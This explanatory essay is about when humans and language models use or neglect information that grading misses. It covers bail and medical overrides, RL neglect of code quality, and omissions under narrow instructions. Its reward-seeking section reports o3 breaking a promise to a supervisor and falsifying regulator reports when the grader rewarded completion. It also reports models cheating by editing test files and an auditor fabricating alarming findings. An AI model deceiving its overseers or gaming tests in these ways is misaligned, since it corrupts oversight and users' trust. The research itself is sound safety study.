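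A related study, *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024), applied the method to 500 chest X-rays. Three radiologists and eight leading models performed about equally well overall at detecting atelectasis, the collapse of part or all of a lung. But for 148 of the patients, all eight models predicted a collapse. The radiologists correctly ruled it out in between 19.0% and 47.6% of the patients in this group who did not have one.

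The radiologists look less impressive under the override formula. The published percentages imply that 106 of these patients had a collapse and 42 did not. One radiologist overrode the models 35 times and was right 18 times, and another overrode them 15 times and was right 8 times. Each therefore made one more correct diagnosis than they would have by following the models. The third overrode them 49 times and was right 20 times, which meant nine fewer correct diagnoses. The radiologists' opinions were informative but barely good enough to act on alone, like the friend's observation that the professor looked tired.

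These radiologists had only the X-ray, so they must have read it differently from the models. The study also defined the correct diagnosis as the majority vote of five other radiologists, which may have favoured human readings. In another experiment in the same study, people did have information that the model lacked. They looked at photographs of teams and guessed whether each had solved an escape-room puzzle, while the model used 33 features taken from each photograph, such as the number of people. The model was right 72.2% of the time and the best group of people 67.3%. Even so, people's guesses helped to predict the result among teams that the model could not distinguish.

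### Bail decisions and the missing outcomes

A judge at a bail hearing sees how the defendant behaves, hears the lawyers and may notice whether any family came. The model that Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained on New York City cases had only the defendant's age, charges and criminal record. They asked whether it could still make better release decisions than judges.

Nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have come to court. Past decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe, which is called the selective labels problem. Suppose 100 defendants have identical records. The judge jails 50 who seem unreliable in person, 20 of whom would have missed court, and releases the other 50, 5 of whom miss it. A model trained on the released defendants learns a risk of 10% and applies it to all 100. If everyone were released, 25 would miss court, not the 10 the model predicted. A researcher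 who filled in the missing outcomes with the model's predictions would wrongly conclude that the judge had jailed 50 people for no reason, because the judge had used good information that the records did not contain.

Kleinberg and colleagues used differences between judges to get around this problem. Judges received similar mixes of cases, but some released many more defendants than others. The researchers started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released, whose outcomes they knew, and used the model to select which of them to jail until the release rate matched that of a stricter judge. This method did not require outcomes for defendants whom the lenient judges had jailed. The model's selections were better than those of the stricter judges.

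The researchers also simulated a policy for all defendants. It could cut missed court dates by about a quarter without jailing more people, or cut the number jailed by about 42% without more missed dates. These larger figures are less certain because they rely on estimated outcomes for people whom judges jailed, although the researchers checked how much hidden differences could change the result. Judges may also have had goals besides court attendance.

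In another, more direct test of whether unmeasured information helped, the researchers trained a second model to imitate the judges' decisions from the same recorded facts. The model reproduced the judges' usual response to a record but left out whatever else had influenced them on the day. It made better decisions than the judges did. If the judges' courtroom impressions had been useful on balance, removing them should have made the decisions worse.

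Factors unrelated to a case can influence a judge. Alur and colleagues cite a study which found that juvenile court judges in Louisiana gave longer sentences after unexpected losses by the state university's football team. The emergency doctors' extra information contained a signal, but the bail judges' seems to have added more noise than signal. Without checking the outcomes, nobody can tell whether people's extra information will add more signal or more noise.

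### Screeners who noticed wrong scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provides better evidence for human overrides. Workers there answer calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide which ones to investigate. In 2016 the county gave them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on government records about the family. Some of the records reached the model incorrectly, often as zeros, so the score workers saw was sometimes wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova recalculated what it should have been.

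The workers' decisions followed the score more closely after the county introduced it, so they were paying attention to it. But they were also more likely to depart from it when it was wrong. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the others. For the highest-risk cases, the software displayed an instruction to investigate unless a supervisor agreed otherwise. Workers investigated 66% of all calls with this instruction, but only 57% of those that had received it by mistake.

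The investigations support the workers' judgment. When social workers investigated calls scored 11 to 15, they opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed score was too low and for 15% of the rest.

This is weaker evidence about broken-leg cues than it looks, because the workers could still open the county's records and see the correct information. Some may have just noticed what the model should have received. De-Arteaga and colleagues also judged overrides mainly against the corrected score. The study therefore shows that people can protect families from a faulty model, but it provides much less evidence about whether they can improve on one that works. All the workers in the earlier period had also learned to make these decisions without a score, and new staff might rely on the score more.

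### Advisers who act on what they learn

College advisers use unmeasured information to decide how to help a student, which is a different task from forecasting. One adviser at Georgia State University learned that a student had a medical condition that made long walks difficult, and helped arrange classes in nearby buildings. The adviser could not have worked out this solution from a prediction of the student's grades, even a perfect one.

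*Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) studied an advising programme there that combined software alerts with regular meetings. Advisers logged each meeting using a list of 20 actions, such as recommending a schedule or warning about slow progress towards a degree. The researchers adapted the swap test to these logs by pairing students with similar records at enrolment and checking whether an adviser's action still helped to predict how the student did that term.

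Five of the 20 actions passed. They accounted for 5,615 of the 8,385 uses in the logs, so the researchers estimate that 67% were "potentially expertly targeted". That figure counts every use of an action that passed, so it may include some that were not expertly targeted. Advice can also change a student's results, and the researchers prove that records of actions and outcomes are not enough to distinguish good targeting from other explanations. For instance, a student who asks for help with next term's schedule probably already plans to return.

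Three of the five actions were associated with worse results, including telling students to make an appointment. That advice may not have caused the worse results, because the advisers' notes indicate that they mostly gave it to students who were already missing meetings. But software could record missed meetings, and the comparison used only facts from enrolment, so part of the advisers' advantage might disappear if the model had those records. The researchers found no significant link between first-year actions and results after four years.

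In the earlier randomised trial, the full programme raised Georgia State's six-year graduation rate by 7%. The trial compared the whole package with ordinary advising, so it cannot show how much of the increase came from the advisers' discretion. There was no significant benefit at any of the other ten institutions.

### A form with no place for the decisive fact

In the Arkansas care assessment, an assessor recorded no foot problems for an amputee because the assessor knew about the amputation but had nowhere to enter this decisive fact. The software applied rules that people had written by hand and did not use machine learning, so no training objective caused the mistake and retraining could not have fixed it. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* distinguishes this kind of automation from software that learns to imitate human decisions and software that learns to predict outcomes.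 A learned model given the same form would have had the same problem, because both depend on someone deciding in advance which facts to record.

Adding a question about amputation would handle this case, just as adding blood thinners to the bleeding score might capture some of what doctors know. Such additions work well for facts that come up often. Broken-leg cues are harder to add because they are rare and varied. A complete table for the professor would need columns for broken legs, funerals, power cuts and much else, and most columns would be empty on almost every Friday. A learned model would also have very few examples from which to estimate the effect of each one.

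The alternative is to let a person change the decision because of a fact the form omits. The agency can record the reason for each override and, where the outcome is later known, count how often overrides for that reason were right. The count would show that overrides for a broken leg are usually right and that overrides because the professor looked tired are not.

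## What language models learn to neglect when a grader rewards them

A form has a fixed set of fields, but a language model can take in almost anything that someone can write down, including an amputation or what the woman in the emergency department told the nurse. Pretraining, the first stage of its training, rewards the model for using such facts, but later stages reward it for using far fewer of them.

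### Why next-word prediction is so broad

In pretraining, the target is the next word of a text (strictly, the next token, which may be only part of a word). The model gives every possible next word a probability, and the loss for a text of n words is

loss = −[log p(w₁) + log p(w₂ | w₁) + … + log p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)].

Suppose one of the training texts is the woman's hospital record, which mentions the collapsed lung early on and, a page later, includes the words "the surgeon inserted a chest drain". A model that ignores the collapse might give "drain" a probability of 2%, for a loss of 3.91 on that word, while one that uses it might give 60%, for a loss of 0.51. Using the collapse, which was useless for grading the nodule, therefore reduces the loss here.

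Over a whole text, the model has to predict everything that follows the collapse, and nearly every fact has some bearing on the words that come after it. The texts are also varied. Vedder argues in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* that models kept learning as developers added more of the web because almost every added page contained something new, "from new forms of typos to new semantic information about the world".

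The training loss counts every word, even typos, whether or not the word matters to anyone, but it doesn't cover facts that nobody writes down. Its broad coverage also affects what information a model uses, which can differ from what the model mentions. If radiologists often leave a finding out of their reports, a model that predicts those reports well will leave it out too.

### From attempt to grade to update

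Reinforcement learning is usually the last stage of training, and Lambert (2026) estimates in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* that it now uses more computing than pretraining. The reward often depends on something a program can check, such as whether code passes a set of tests.

Training repeats three steps:

1. The model attempts a task several times. The attempts differ because the model picks its words partly at random. In a small experiment by Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, it wrote 16 answers to each prompt.
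2. A grader gives each attempt a number. Zhong had the model mark its own answers from 0 to 9. For code, the number might be 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail.
3. Training adjusts the weights so that attempts with above-average grades become more likely and the others less likely.

*Watch a Brain Learn* (Bhatia and Banerjee, 2026) illustrates the same idea with a simulated creature whose brain has three adjustable numbers. The numbers change slightly at random before each try, and if the try goes better than earlier ones, they shift in the direction of that change. Language models use a more efficient calculation, but they too learn from a score that comes without an explanation. If two programs both pass the tests and only one has clear documentation, both get a 1 and training reinforces them equally.

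It doesn't follow that documentation will disappear. Imagine 100 attempts at a programming task. Of the 50 with documentation, 20 pass the tests, and of the 50 without it, 25 pass. If an update doubles the weight of every passing attempt, the documented ones have a weight of 70 out of 145, so their share falls from 50% to 48.3%. For small updates, the change is proportional to the covariance between documentation (D) and passing:

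P(D and pass) − P(D) × P(pass) = 0.20 − 0.50 × 0.45 = −0.025.

If attempts with and without documentation had passed equally often, the covariance would be zero and documentation would stay as common as before. It declines here only because attempts that include it score slightly lower, perhaps because writing it takes time. If careful attempts were more likely both to pass and to include documentation, it would become more common without anyone rewarding it. Real training is more complicated, since an update based on one attempt also affects similar ones. Still, the lack of a reward for a quality is not enough to predict that a model will lose it.

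### Code that passes its tests

Programming is a good domain for studying whether models neglect qualities that aren't scored, because tests check only part of what a project needs. Maintainers also expect changes to follow the project's conventions, which a coding agent (a model that can read and edit files and run commands) can find in the existing code. An agent that would write the same change whatever the conventions were is neglecting relevant evidence.

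*Research Update* (2025) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared whether an agent's code passed tests with whether a project could accept it. METR gave 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The tasks had taken the projects' developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent could not see the developers' tests, and its code passed them in 38% of runs (give or take 19 points). METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's changes by hand, one per task, and found none that a project could accept as it stood.

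| Problem | In 11 changes that failed the tests | In 4 changes that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function wrong or incomplete | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or inadequate documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

One of the four was a function for cutting up text without splitting emoji. It did the same thing as the human version, but it was longer, did not use an existing function that would have done part of the work, and lacked adequate tests and documentation. METR estimated that it needed 15 minutes of repair. The average for the four was 26 minutes, about a third of the time the original work took.

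Four passing changes are a small sample, and the reviewers did not maintain these projects. A larger study by METR (2026) addressed both problems. Four active maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 changes by five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark that scores changes with automatic tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human changes that the projects had already accepted, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each change. They approved only 68% of the human changes, so METR divided each model's approval rate by 0.68. A model with 34% approval therefore scores 50%.

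Even with this adjustment, approval rates were 24.2 percentage points below the benchmark scores on average, and maintainers would have rejected about half the changes that passed the tests. The unadjusted gap was 34.9 points. METR had told the maintainers not to object to missing tests, so the gap might have been larger under a stricter review.

Some rejections were for code that didn't solve the problem or broke something else, which the tests had failed to catch, rather than for unscored qualities. Others were for poor style or disregard of the project's standards. GPT-5 did considerably worse on code quality than the Anthropic models, and most of the improvement from Claude 4 Opus to 4.5 Sonnet was in code quality. The size of the gap was measured on an earlier generation of agents. The newest dates from 2025, and METR warns that later models might do better.

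### Ability, instructions or training

These gaps do not show that reinforcement learning caused the neglect. The agents may have been unable to write good documentation, or may not have known that anyone wanted it. METR says it is not claiming a limit on the agents' ability, and it expects better prompts to fix many of the problems. The agents also had only one attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after getting comments.

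Poor instructions explain some of the 2025 failures better than others. METR's prompt didn't ask the agent to document the code, which could explain why documentation was missing. But the prompt did tell the agent to run any formatting checks the project had and to include the code it used for testing. Three of the four passing changes still had formatting or typing errors, and all four had too few tests. The agent may have tried to follow these instructions and failed.

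A model that lacks the ability to do better should not improve when given an incentive. If training caused the neglect, the neglected quality should decline during a reinforcement learning run with a fixed task and instructions, or survive in a second copy of the model trained with a more complete grade. METR compared finished models and ran none of these tests. Its results fit learned neglect, but they also fit the simpler explanation that pretraining left the agents mediocre at documentation and later training gave little reward for improving.

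### Teaching a model what its grader wants

A cleaner test is to change only what the model believes about its grader, keeping the model, task and instructions the same. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), using several saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from one long reinforcement learning run. The run trained for capabilities and included no safety training. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

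They made two copies of each version and trained them on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and style guides. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one way of writing a list in Python and users preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The documents never showed a model acting on them. If f is the first way of writing a list, the measure is

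gap = rate of f when the grader prefers f − rate of f when users prefer f,

which is positive if the model sides with the grader. (For most comparisons they converted the rates to log-odds, so that rates near 0% or 100% would not hide a difference.)

The parties' preferences have to conflict. In early trials the documents described only one party's wishes, and models inferred that the other parties would agree, so nobody could tell whom a model was trying to please. The preferences were put in documents rather than in the prompt, which would have been simpler, because a model might disbelieve a prompt or realise that it was being tested.

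Across 14 coding tests, the average gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late versions, whether the grader was compared with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. The gaps among those three changed much less. Training had therefore increased the grader's influence in particular, although the increase was small or uncertain on some tests.

The researchers then tested honesty instead of style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use an editing tool, but it could finish the task only by using that tool. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

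| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

When the grader rewarded finishing, the odds of a broken promise rose about twofold for the early version and about 68-fold for the late version. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed the same pattern.

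The late version kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed that honesty would be rewarded, so lack of ability cannot explain its result. The instructions cannot explain it either, because they were the same for both copies. In one example that the researchers selected, the model recalled that the leadership treats any lie as a failure, reasoned that the tests would fail if it told the truth, and broke the promise. It had the relevant evidence but gave it too little weight. However, the two preferences always changed together, so the experiment measures only which party has more influence. The model may still respond somewhat to the other party.

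The evidence comes from a single run, and mostly from short programming tasks. Training on invented documents could also have unintended effects on a model. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please leadership and one to please the user. The method identified the first two correctly, but in three of four tests the user-pleasing model appeared to favour the grader slightly, which they attribute to weak training. The method also gave the expected result for two models that Redwood Research, a safety group, had trained in a setting where they learned to cheat by editing test files. On one style choice, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points for one of these models, against 33 for the same model without that training. For the other, it was 15 points, against 2.

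Newer models show related signs. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that, in about 5% of sampled training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity indicated awareness of a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward. This is stronger evidence than a successful probe because it shows the model was using the information.

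### More varied training

Developers can often weaken a shortcut by varying the training data until the easy cue stops predicting the target. This may not work when the shortcut is guessing what the grader will reward, because every reinforcement learning task has a grader. An honest model and a model that guesses correctly can earn the same rewards on every task.

More varied reinforcement learning might make reward-seeking more likely to emerge. *Physics of RL* argues this using a simple mathematical model, in which reasoning about reward can start out very rare and still dominate after training, as long as the training is varied enough.

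Some invented numbers show why. Suppose a model starts out 1,000 times as likely to use a trick that suits one kind of task as to reason about the grader. Both strategies work equally well, and each update multiplies the weight of a successful strategy by 1.01. After 1,000 updates on one kind of task, both have grown by the same factor, so the trick is still 1,000 times as likely. If the 1,000 updates are instead spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, each with its own trick, then each trick gets only 10 updates. Reasoning about the grader gets all 1,000 because it works on every task, and it ends up about 19 times as likely as any one of the tricks.

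This assumes that what a model learns about graders on one task carries over fully to the others. If it carries over poorly, the advantage shrinks. The o3 results fit the hypothesis but don't test it, because the researchers compared earlier and later versions from one run and did not change how varied the training was. To settle such arguments by measurement, Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduce Trait Selection Decomposition in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). The framework quantifies the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training.

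### Whether richer grading closes the gap

If a grader doesn't score documentation, a developer can add it to the grade. Tests cannot measure whether an explanation is clear, so another language model would usually have to grade it. METR considers how well such models grade important to whether the gap it measured will last.

A model rewarded with a judge's score can learn to exploit the judge. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained an auditor, a model that investigates other models for hidden bad behaviour. They first rewarded it for how concerning its findings were, and then for identifying behaviour they had planted. With these rewards, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it hadn't established. Asking a judge to compare two investigations of the same model worked better. They also had to include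 models with nothing to find, because otherwise the auditor raised too many false alarms.

With those changes, a small model's audit quality reached 72.7, compared with 68.0 for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6. The realism of its investigations also rose, from 4.6 to 14.0, although the researchers had not set out to optimise it separately. This is consistent with the covariance calculation, in which a quality can improve without its own reward if it is correlated with something the judge rewards. The judge saw whole investigations, so it may also have rewarded realism directly.

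Another approach is to reward broad qualities such as truthfulness in realistic situations. OpenAI reported that this improved behaviour well beyond the situations used in training. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results on one open model, GPT-OSS-20B, but found much weaker effects on others. They suspect that their training data was not good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve.

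Nobody has yet run the corresponding experiment on METR's problem. It would train one copy of a coding model on tests alone and another on tests plus a maintainer's judgment, then have other maintainers review the results. Even a clear success would leave the difficulty that the o3 experiment exposed, which is that the late version was honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A grade that covers more than tests could teach such a model to write good documentation and keep its promises wherever it expects someone to check, without making it more responsive to what its users want when it expects no check.

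## What language models leave out when instructions are narrow

A narrow request can also lead a model to leave out the woman's collapsed lung, even if the model is able to report it. Psychologists studied a similar mistake in people for decades before anyone tested language models for it.

### Inattentional blindness in people

In *Gorillas in our midst*, Simons and Chabris (1999) had people watch a video and count the passes made by basketball players in white shirts. Partway through, a woman in a gorilla suit walked into the scene, thumped her chest and left. About half the viewers did not notice her. This is inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something in plain view while attending to something else. People can still miss things when they expect a surprise. In Smithsonian Magazine's *But Did You See the Gorilla?*, Daniel Simons describes a 2010 sequel in which viewers who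 knew a gorilla would appear were so intent on spotting it that they missed other odd events.

*Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes a version for experts that Drew, Võ and Wolfe published in 2013. Twenty-four experienced radiologists searched five CT scans for lung nodules. The last scan included a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of the average nodule. Twenty of the 24 radiologists (83%) did not report it, although eye tracking showed that 12 of them had looked straight at it. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The (Really Scary) Invisible Gorilla*, all of them saw the gorilla when they looked at the scan again, so their eyesight was not the problem. In a press release from Brigham and Women's Hospital, Wolfe attributed the misses to how the radiologists had framed their task: "They were looking for cancer nodules, not gorillas."

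Hults and colleagues (2024), in *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, found five radiology studies of the effect. Some used real abnormalities, such as a large breast mass, instead of a gorilla, which could be harmless to miss because it is not a medical finding. It is not clear how much expertise helps. In the 2013 test, the radiologists did slightly better than the untrained volunteers, none of whom reported the gorilla, but Robson and Tangen (2023), in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, argue that expertise can also make the effect worse.

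"Blindness" may be too strong a word for failing to notice something while focused on a task. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Zhou and Firestone, 2024) reports five experiments with 25,000 people. In the first, a red line appeared briefly while people were comparing the arms of a cross, and 28.6% said afterwards that they had noticed nothing unusual. When told about the line and asked which side it had been on, 63.6% of those people chose correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. As a group, they had taken in some information about the line. Similarly, a network can encode evidence that its output doesn't reflect.

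### Radiology texts with a second finding

Shin tested whether a narrow instruction has a comparable effect on language models. Combining eight descriptions of a lung nodule with eight dangerous findings produced 64 short texts, some of which closely match the woman's scan. Four models received every text with each of three instructions:

- Focused: provide a detailed work-up of the nodule.
- Exclusive: report only the nodule and mention nothing else.
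- Open: report all clinically significant findings.

Two language models judged whether each answer mentioned the danger, and a mention counted only if both judges agreed. The table shows how often each tested model mentioned the danger.

| Model | Focused | Exclusive | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8% | 0% | about 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9% | 0% | about 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48% | 0% | about 100% |
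| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53% | 0% | about 100% |

With the focused instruction, GPT-4o's open report rate is 1.00 and its narrow report rate is 0.08, a gap of 0.92. GPT-4o did no better than its smaller counterpart, so a larger model is not necessarily safer in this respect.

The texts are invented and state the danger in words, which probably explains the high open rates. A model working from a real scan would first have to detect the collapse. The 64 texts also reuse the same eight nodules and eight dangers, so the effective sample is smaller than 64. Allowing for this, the 95% interval for the focused rate is 0% to 23% for GPT-4o and 33% to 73% for Haiku. The difference between those two models is therefore fairly secure, but the difference between Haiku and Sonnet could easily be due to chance.

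The judges, GPT-4o mini and Haiku, were also two of the four models being tested. When GPT-4o mini alone scored Haiku's answers, no rate changed by more than five percentage points. Shin spot-checked the judgments but did not have radiologists score the answers.

The effect was weaker in 36 driving texts, which paired a request about the vehicle ahead with a hazard such as a child entering the road. Models reported the hazard 58% to 97% of the time under the focused instruction and 8% to 33% under the exclusive one. Shin attributes the weaker effect to these hazards being more conspicuous than the radiology findings.

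A further test on 24 of the radiology texts varied the number of specific questions about the nodule. The models always reported the danger when asked no such questions, but almost never when asked one. Haiku's rate rose to 88% with three questions, while the OpenAI models stayed at zero. Answers averaged 189 characters with one question and 1,046 with three, and Shin suggests that a narrow request leads models to omit the danger by making their answers short. That fits Haiku's results but doesn't explain why the OpenAI models omitted the danger from longer answers too.

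### Why the omission rate is 92% in one analysis and 80% in another

Both figures describe GPT-4o's answers to the focused instruction. For the 92% figure, the judges read only the first 1,500 characters of each answer. Three weeks later, Shin reran the 64 texts to check whether the models had done the nodule work-up properly, and this time the judges read the full answers. GPT-4o omitted the danger from 80% of its answers. For GPT-4o mini, the figure fell from 91% to 81%.

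For GPT-4o, this is a change from about 5 mentions in 64 answers to about 13. Some of the extra mentions may have come late in long answers, where the first judges could not have seen them. OpenAI may also have updated the models in the meantime, and answers can vary from run to run. The length limit and the date changed together, so we can't separate these explanations by comparing the two runs. Judging only the first 1,500 characters of the second set of answers would show how much the limit matters. Until someone does that, 80% is the better estimate of the omission rate for a person reading the whole answer. The image tests and the tests of larger models used the same limit, so they may also overstate omissions.

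The second run also showed that the models omitted the danger even when they did the requested task well. GPT-4o completed the nodule work-up in 88% of its answers and GPT-4o mini in 91%. In 69% to 75% of cases, the answer contained a complete work-up but didn't mention the danger. A benchmark that scored only the nodule work-up would count all of these answers as successes.

### Counting ribs

For a closer parallel to the gorilla, Shin made 48 test pictures by pasting a yellow star or a faint disc onto the left or right of 12 chest images. Shin asked the models either to count the pairs of ribs or to describe everything they could see, "including anything unexpected or artificial". The table shows how often they reported the star.

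| Model | Counting ribs | Open description |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 96% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 79% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54% | 88% |

The open request is a strong hint, and it sometimes produced false reports. On images with no added object, GPT-4o reported one 36% of the time, while the other models did so between 0% and 18% of the time. No model reported a nonexistent object while counting ribs.

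A later audit found that two of the 12 images were duplicates of others, one was an anatomical drawing, and one was a photograph of X-ray equipment. Removing these lowered GPT-4o's gap for the star from 0.96 to 0.94 and did not change the direction of any other comparison. A more serious limit is that a star on an X-ray is not an injury, and leaving it out of a rib count harms nobody. Shin also tried real X-rays with nothing added. One model reported an enlarged heart when given an open request but omitted it when asked to count ribs. However, the judges disagreed too often about real findings to give a reliable rate.

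### GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Opus 4.8

Shin then gave 24 of the radiology texts to three larger models. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported the danger in at most 9% of its answers to the focused and exclusive instructions, and GPT-5 never reported it. Claude Opus 4.8 reported it in 83% to 96% of its answers, one of which mentioned "a critical finding that I can't ethically ignore despite the nodule-only request". In a further test, Opus 4.8 still reported the danger 96% of the time when the instruction forbade any mention of other findings or safety concerns and defined such a mention as a failure.

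GPT-5's result of zero is less certain than it looks because the model often used up its output allowance on reasoning and returned nothing. This left only 9 usable comparisons for the focused instruction and 21 for the exclusive one. A model that reported 28% of dangers would still omit nine in a row about one time in 20. The missing answers may also differ from the rest, since they come from the cases where the model reasoned longest.

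A model can follow a narrow request and still report an emergency, as Opus 4.8 did. The reason it differs from the others is unknown. Shin suggests that developers give different weights in training to following instructions and to reporting dangers, perhaps through rewards, but did not test this. All seven models were available by June 2026, so the rates may not hold for later ones.

### Whether the models merely obeyed

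The models may have left out other findings simply because they were following instructions. This is hard to rule out for the exclusive instruction, which told them to mention nothing else. A report rate of 0% there shows that a model followed the instruction, and surprisingly, Opus 4.8 usually didn't. The focused instruction is a better test because asking for a detailed work-up of a nodule doesn't forbid mentioning a collapsed lung.

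Shin replies that instructions cause the human effect too, since viewers who miss the gorilla have been told to count passes. In one study Shin cites, 11 of 12 ophthalmologists missed signs of iron toxicity when the question was whether to rule out melanoma. If Shin is right, obedience is the mechanism behind the omission rather than a rival explanation for it. Shin adds that obedience makes the safety problem worse, because the more faithfully a model follows a badly chosen question, the more it leaves out.

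This reply works for the safety problem, but it gives less support to the comparison with blindness. In the gorilla experiments, researchers asked people afterwards whether they had noticed anything unusual, and many said no. The models were not asked a follow-up question. Some might have answered it correctly, which would mean they had the information but did not report it. Shin defines the gap only by what a model reports and expects the underlying mechanism to differ from the human one, so readers should not take the word "inattentional" too literally. The percentages are not comparable either, because the radiologists searched images while the models read a few sentences. *Don't blink* (Kates, Perche and colleagues, 2021) describes a closer human parallel, in which physicians interpreted four written radiology reports, one of which contained either a misplaced examination finding or a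 line from the television series *Doctor Who*.

Following narrow instructions is also a weak excuse for a model that does a radiologist's job. According to *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, the profession typically expects radiologists to report significant findings that they weren't looking for. The review adds that many such findings need no action, and that reporting them can cause worry and unnecessary treatment. That is a good reason to leave out a harmless cyst, but not a tension pneumothorax, which needs emergency treatment.

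### Adding a second reviewer

A hospital may still want narrow reports, which are cheaper to produce and easier to check. Shin therefore tried adding a second model. GPT-4o mini wrote a focused report on each of 24 texts and omitted the danger every time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then received each report with its original text, was told to flag any critical finding the report had left out, and flagged the omission in all 24 cases.

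This is less surprising than it sounds, because Sonnet had already reported nearly every danger when given an open request, and the reviewer's instruction is much the same. The number of false alerts is more useful. The reviewer raised three on 24 texts that contained no danger, a rate of 0.12. In one, it disputed the recommended follow-up for the nodule, and in the other two, it flagged reassuring details that the report had left out. It did not invent an emergency in any of them.

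Even a false-alert rate of 12% can create a lot of extra work when real dangers are rare. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 scans show a danger that the narrow report omits. A reviewer that catches all 20 would also raise about 118 false alerts on the other 980 scans, so only one alert in seven would be real. Because the estimate comes from just 24 texts, the actual false-alert rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 32%.

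Asking about danger can cause much worse errors with video. In *From Sports to Safety*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 2,440 clips of sports accidents and 448 of safe play. They stopped each accident clip at the earliest visible sign of trouble and each safe clip at its most vigorous moment. When the prompt asked for a description of the situation and the most important things to watch, Doubao-Seed-1.8 warned of danger in 59% of the accident clips and 13% of the safe ones. When the prompt asked directly whether there was any danger, it warned in 88% of both, so its warnings did not help tell the two apart. The same change raised GPT-5's false alarm rate from 28% to 59%.

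A model that reports more dangers in response to an open request may not have detected more. Shin checked for this using the images with no star or disc and the reviewer's 24 harmless texts. The main text experiment had no harmless cases, but a false alarm there would have counted as a report only if it named the right danger.

### Failing to combine clues

Shin's model only had to repeat a finding stated in the text. *MixRea* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also uses the term "inattentional blindness", but its test requires models to draw a conclusion from two clues. The test has 2,246 multiple-choice questions about short stories. One clue is in the question and the other is somewhere in the story. Each answer option describes two events.

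Here is an invented example. A story mentions in passing that Tom's flatmate has borrowed his car. The question asks what would happen if Tom woke up late for work. The best answer has to fit both facts. The last column of the table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most accurate of the 21 models, chose each kind of option. (The 14.1% and 8.6% follow from other rates that the researchers published.)

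| Option | Fits the question | Fits the clue in the story | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom skips breakfast and takes the bus | Yes | Yes | 67.9% |
| Tom skips breakfast and drives to work | Yes | No, contradicts it | 14.1% |
| Tom has a long breakfast and takes the bus | No | Yes | 8.6% |
| Tom skips breakfast and buys a lamp | Yes | Unrelated | 9.4% |

Cai and colleagues treat only the last kind of answer as ignoring the clue outright. Across the 21 models, it made up between 9% and 21% of answers. Gemini more often chose an event that contradicted the clue. However, a model that ignored the borrowed car could still choose the bus over driving or buying a lamp, so some of the contradictions may also come from ignoring the clue.

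Further tests suggest that the models have difficulty combining clues. They did well when a question depended on only one of the two clues, whether it was in the question or in the story. Accuracy fell considerably when they had to use both, even when both were stated openly. It fell further when one clue was implicit, so the models probably also overlook clues. Rewording the request helped far less than it did in Shin's study. In the researchers' best method, the model first writes extra questions about the story, then selects the useful ones to include with the original task. This raised accuracy by at most 5.3 percentage points.

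MixRea's other main measure is consistency, the share of stories for which a model answers every question correctly. Gemini scored highest, at 42.8%. Cai and colleagues see the drop from its 67.9% accuracy on individual questions as a sign of unstable reasoning, but most of the drop comes from requiring several correct answers at once. Stories have about three questions on average, and a model that got each one right 67.9% of the time, independently of the others, would get all three right only 31% of the time (0.679³). Gemini's consistency is higher than that, so its errors are, if anything, concentrated in particular stories.

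### Problems hidden in the request

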